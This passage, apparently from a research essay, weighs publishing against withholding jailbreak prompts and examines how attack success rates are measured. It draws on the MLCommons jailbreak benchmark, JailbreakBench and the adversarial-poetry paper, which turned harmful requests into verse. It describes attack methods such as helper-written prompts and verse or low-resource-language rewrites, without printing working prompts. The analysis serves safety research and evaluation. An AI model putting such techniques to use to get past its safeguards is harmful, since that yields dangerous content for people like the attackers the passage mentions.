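The case against secrecy has become stronger since then. Agents can rebuild many attacks in half an hour, submission systems leak, and some researchers who refuse to sign a developer's confidentiality agreement post their jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a software patch. Secrecy can also make defenders complacent. A company that believes nobody has the prompts may postpone the fix, and its customers may keep trusting a product they would otherwise have restricted. In the worst case, attackers rebuild the method while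 defenders who follow the rules still don't have it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that confidentiality agreements prevent the public and policymakers from seeing how great the risks are or how quickly developers respond.

Anthropic also writes that security through obscurity "is no longer viable", by which it means that AI now helps criminals understand unusual computer systems that once confused them. This is not direct evidence about whether researchers should publish their prompts.

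The best defence of withholding detail is Partnership on AI's point that partial release can reduce and delay misuse without stopping everyone. Some of the people it might stop intend serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. An obstacle that stopped nine in ten such people would still be useful, even though the tenth would remain dangerous.

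The charge of complacency applies mainly to authors who conceal a weakness altogether. Under tiered disclosure, everyone learns that the weakness exists, and the affected company should have the prompts. The first objection is harder to answer, because the more clearly a paper explains the mechanism to defenders, the more easily an attacker's coding agent can fill in the withheld details.

On balance, it is better to withhold the exact wording of a mild jailbreak of a hosted chatbot only until the developer has blocked it. More caution is warranted with a program that generates new jailbreak prompts.

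Open-weight models are harder to judge. Withholding a jailbreak prompt does almost nothing to stop someone who wants harmful text from a downloadable model, even though the permanence of the model's flaws looks like a strong reason to withhold it. That person rarely needs a clever jailbreak because they can switch to an uncensored version, as the attacker in the Talos logs did, so u is close to zero for this kind of misuse.

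Withholding detail can prevent more misuse when the open-weight model runs inside someone else's product. If one of the three shops runs its assistant on a downloaded model, the rival teapot seller has to get past that model and cannot replace it with an uncensored one. A prompt that works may keep working until the shop changes its software, which may take a small shop a long time. Researchers who publish attacks on open-weight models should therefore ask who runs the copies. If the likely victims are businesses that cannot easily update, there is a good case for withholding the exact prompts even when the harm is modest, provided the businesses can get them.

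## What withholding costs in replication and measurement

Other researchers also need the withheld prompts to check whether an attack works as well as reported. Attack papers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. This rate depends not only on the attack but also on the model, the requests, the method of judging responses, and many small settings. A researcher who lacks those details and gets a different rate cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the two tests differed.

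### Why one attack gets many success rates

Hong and colleagues treat every measurement as a combination of five parts: the target model, the attack, any defence around the model, the sample of requests, and the judge, which is often another language model. Two results are directly comparable only if all five parts and their settings match. To see how much the parts matter, they ran 20 attacks on 11 models, with nine defences and three judges, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout.

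One of the attacks uses a helper model to write part of the prompt. Against the same target, with the same requests and judge, it succeeded 27% of the time with one helper and 61% with another. Some of the variation came from the helpers' own safeguards. Two of the four helpers refused to write the prompt for 12% and 14% of the requests, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. The helpers also succeeded on different requests, so an attacker who tried all four would have succeeded on 88% of them. If a paper names this attack but not the helper, readers can't tell much about how often the attack will succeed.

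The judge's input can matter even more. Hong and colleagues saved the responses from that experiment and had one automated judge score the same responses twice, deciding whether each one carried out a given request. Given the full attack prompt as the request, the judge marked between 83% and 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on the helper. Given the original plain request, it marked between 3% and 18%.

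Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar gap between two judging methods. For attacks that use languages with little training text, keyword matching gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with stricter scoring instructions gave 2.7%. Keyword matching typically looks for stock refusal phrases, so it probably counted a lot of useless text as success. The number of attempts also matters. When the researchers sent each request 100 times without a jailbreak, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the stricter judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

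A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Ministral-8B, a small model tested by Hong and colleagues, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8%, on average, after the attacks had rewritten them. In some cases the model could not make sense of the rewritten request, so the lower rate does not mean the attacks made it safer. Readers can discover this only by looking at the prompts and responses.

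Rebuilding an attack from its paper is a partial substitute for the original files. When Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild published attacks, two came within about two percentage points of the published rates on the same kind of test. A third scored 72.4% against a published 58.9%, and a fourth scored 86% against a published 94%. A rebuilt attack can therefore show that a method works, but it is weak evidence that the published rate was measured correctly.

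A researcher needs the attack prompts to repeat a test, but can often re-score it with only the responses and the original requests. Logs of failed attempts show whether the target resisted or the attack never reached it. For example, the logs that Owiredu-Ashley released show that the attacking model refused three times to produce a prompt, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more resistant than it may have been. Releasing logs without the attack prompts is a good compromise for a small study like this one, although nobody can repeat its 15 conversations exactly.

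### What an outsider can check in the MLCommons benchmark

JailbreakBench requires submitted attacks to be public, which makes results much easier to check. According to Maple and colleagues, it also has a fixed set of harmful behaviours, standard assumptions about the attacker, and shared evaluation settings. A sceptic can send the same prompts to the same model and apply the same judge. Other teams can reuse the material, as Hong and colleagues did for part of their sample.

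Even when a study's files are public, other researchers may not be able to repeat it exactly, because the developer of a hosted chatbot may change or withdraw the model. Hong and colleagues therefore call results for such models "timestamped measurements". An open-weight model does not change once a researcher has downloaded it. All eight models in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark are open-weight, so its results would be unusually easy to check if outsiders had the prompts.

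MLCommons published the rise in unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but neither the prompts nor the code behind it. That leaves an outsider with these options:

| Check | What it requires | Possible for an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the overall rates | Results for each hazard | Yes |
| Apply the scoring rubric to new attacks | The rubric | Yes |
| Score the original responses again | The responses | No |
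| Repeat the test on the same models | The prompts and settings | No |
| Judge whether the chosen attacks were typical | The list of attacks | No |

The arithmetic is correct: the rates for the eleven hazards do average 11.08% and 18.65%. But the published figures also reveal a puzzle about the automated evaluator, which wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones when MLCommons compared it with human labels. If *p* is the true share of unsafe responses, an evaluator with those error rates would report

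0.836*p* + 0.379(1 − *p*)

This would be 37.9% even if every response were safe, and higher if any were unsafe. Both published rates are far below that, so the evaluator must have flagged safe responses much less often in the main test than in the comparison with human labels. This may be because the main test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Readers can work out that the published error rates do not apply to the headline result, but they cannot find the correct rates without the responses.

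Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to requests rewritten as jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, that the evaluator may have failed to understand the responses, or that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. Only the last explanation would be good news for safety, and they say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. Reading the transcripts would probably settle many of the cases, but only authorised reviewers can read them.

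Comparisons over time are also difficult. The rise under attack was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed. With open materials, anyone could run the old attacks on the new models to check whether they had improved.

Keeping the prompts secret also limited which models MLCommons tested. It left out closed models partly because it could not control what their developers did with the prompts. Some developers' terms of service may also forbid such testing. The results therefore don't cover the leading commercial chatbots.

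### The margin of error with 24 requests

Some results would not have been worth much even with every prompt public. MLCommons tested each model on 24 plain requests per hazard. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 20% of them. If the requests are independent of each other, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 24) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Comparing two models is harder still. If one scores 20% and the other 40%, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 points, which is larger than the difference itself. MLCommons would need about 246 requests per hazard, ten times as many as it used, to bring the margin for one model down to five points.

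MLCommons collected more responses under attack, because it rewrote the same requests with eleven different attacks. If that gave 264 attacked responses per hazard for each model, and all of them were independent, the margin would be about five points. But a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse another. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the versions are unrelated and 1 if they always get the same result. The effective number of responses is then

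264 / (1 + 10ρ)

With an invented but plausible ρ of 0.3, the 264 responses are worth only 66 independent ones, and the margin is about ten points.

These margins cover only chance variation among requests, not the evaluator's mistakes. They also assume a random sample, but two reviewers picked the 24 requests for being clear and easy to rewrite. MLCommons would not publish results for each model and hazard without proper margins of error. A larger sample and a better evaluator would remove that obstacle, though for weapons the danger would remain a separate reason for secrecy.

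### When publishing the prompts spoils the test

Withholding material can protect a measurement as well as the public. A benchmark is contaminated if its test material gets into a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and MLCommons withheld its prompts partly to prevent this. It also kept its judges private, since a developer could build the same judge into a product and filter out everything it flags.

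The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has only part of this protection. Its plain requests came from a public practice set, so developers could have trained their models to refuse them. Such training would have lowered the 11.08% figure and could exaggerate the rise under attack. MLCommons plans to switch to requests from its private set.

The same problem can affect tests of attacking models. Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacking model partly on three public benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, and took the five test objectives from those benchmarks. The model may therefore have done better on those objectives than it would have on unfamiliar ones.

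In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well benchmarks guard against such problems. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for every precaution that lowers it. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, the risk is 0.8. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that supplied the requests for the jailbreak test, restricts such runs. McGregor and colleagues judged that this restriction cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.24 and earns AILuminate about 0.56 points.

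One of BenchRisk's five categories is longevity, or how well a benchmark stays reliable over time. AILuminate scored highest of the 26 benchmarks, with 75 out of 100, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, with 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28, and six scored zero. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to academic publishing, which encourages researchers to release their data so that others can replicate the work. Neither AILuminate nor the private version of ARC-AGI is meant to make replication possible.

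The longevity score is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks. It gives points for keeping test material private, so private benchmarks are bound to do well, and it relies on experts' estimates of how much each precaution helps. McGregor and colleagues checked how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slower on the private ARC-AGI than on the others, but they considered the sample far too small to support a conclusion. They do not recommend secrecy for every benchmark, since open ones can be more useful for science. Some of them also worked on AILuminate, and several co-wrote the MLCommons jailbreak paper.

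Contamination matters only for tests that someone plans to use again. Once the three shops have blocked the teapot sentences, nobody needs to keep them private for next year's test. An evaluator that plans to retest can publish a random half of its prompts and keep the other half private. Outsiders can then check the published half, and a model that later does much better on those prompts than on the private ones was probably trained on them. Maple and colleagues mention other approaches, including a benchmark that controls access to its dataset and a method that regenerates the prompts.

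### The adversarial poetry paper

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported that harmful requests written as verse got past the safeguards of many models. They wrote 20 poems by hand and tried each one on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe. They also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, which raised the share of unsafe responses from 8.08% to 43.07%.

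The paper omits the 20 poems for safety and prints a harmless stand-in. Eight of the poems concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, so there was a good case for withholding at least those. The paper does include the names of the models and judges, the scoring criteria, and the results by model and by poem subject.

Readers can check several claims against those results. According to the abstract, verse made attacks up to 18 times more successful, but that figure comes from one model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. Across all the models, the increase was about fivefold. The word "universal" in the title also needs qualifying, because GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe response to any of the 20 handmade poems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the verse requests than on the prose ones. Readers can also see a possible source of bias in the list of models,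 since all three judges were among the 25 models tested. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, also turned the 1,200 requests into verse, so it helped write the attacks, responded to them and judged the responses.

Readers also need the poems to judge how typical they are. One caption calls them the "Top 20", so the researchers may have chosen them from a larger set. If they chose the most successful ones, 62% overstates how well a typical poem would work. Other researchers also cannot repeat the larger experiment exactly, because DeepSeek-R1 received five of the withheld poems as examples of style.

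Bisconti and colleagues had run into the same difficulty themselves when they compared their 8.08% rate of unsafe responses to plain requests with the 20.11% reported by MLCommons. They could not assume that the two teams had applied the same standard, because the thresholds of the MLCommons evaluator were "not fully reproducible".

The finding attracted wide attention, including from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). No one seems to have clearly repeated the experiment independently. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) appears to be a commentary rather than a new test. It discusses the result in relation to Portuguese and cautions that the original was a preprint without peer review. The original team published a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which found a similar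 weakness using stories. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) analyzed adversarial poems and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. It attributes the effect to accumulated irregularities in format, which casts some doubt on whether poetry as such is the cause.

These later papers make it more likely that unusual styles weaken safeguards, but they do not establish whether 62% was the right figure for the original poems. Anyone can write new poems and test the general idea, so withholding the originals has not stopped research. It has not stopped attackers from copying the idea either, though it does deny them ready-made prompts. An outside checker could have confirmed the original result without making the poems public. Twenty poems and 25 models produce only 500 responses, so rescoring them would have been a fairly small job.

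### Access to files on request

Authors who withhold files could avoid much of the harm to replication and measurement by sharing them with researchers who ask. How often they do so in AI security is unclear, and existing access schemes do not report how many requests they receive or approve. Navaie's pilot study found no independent checks of ten alignment papers, and only one of the ten met the study's standard for transparency. Navaie did not ask the authors for files, so the study cannot show whether the lack of checks came from refused requests or from a lack of interest.

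Sharing files on request would be straightforward to test directly. Researchers could ask for the files that papers offer on request, give an ordinary scientific reason, and record who replies, how long replies take, and whether the files are enough to repeat the result. About 100 requests would be enough to estimate the response rate to within ten percentage points.

The rate could well be low. Lent and colleagues found no working code for 36% of the language-security papers they examined, and a private file could easily be harder to get because the author has to answer an email.
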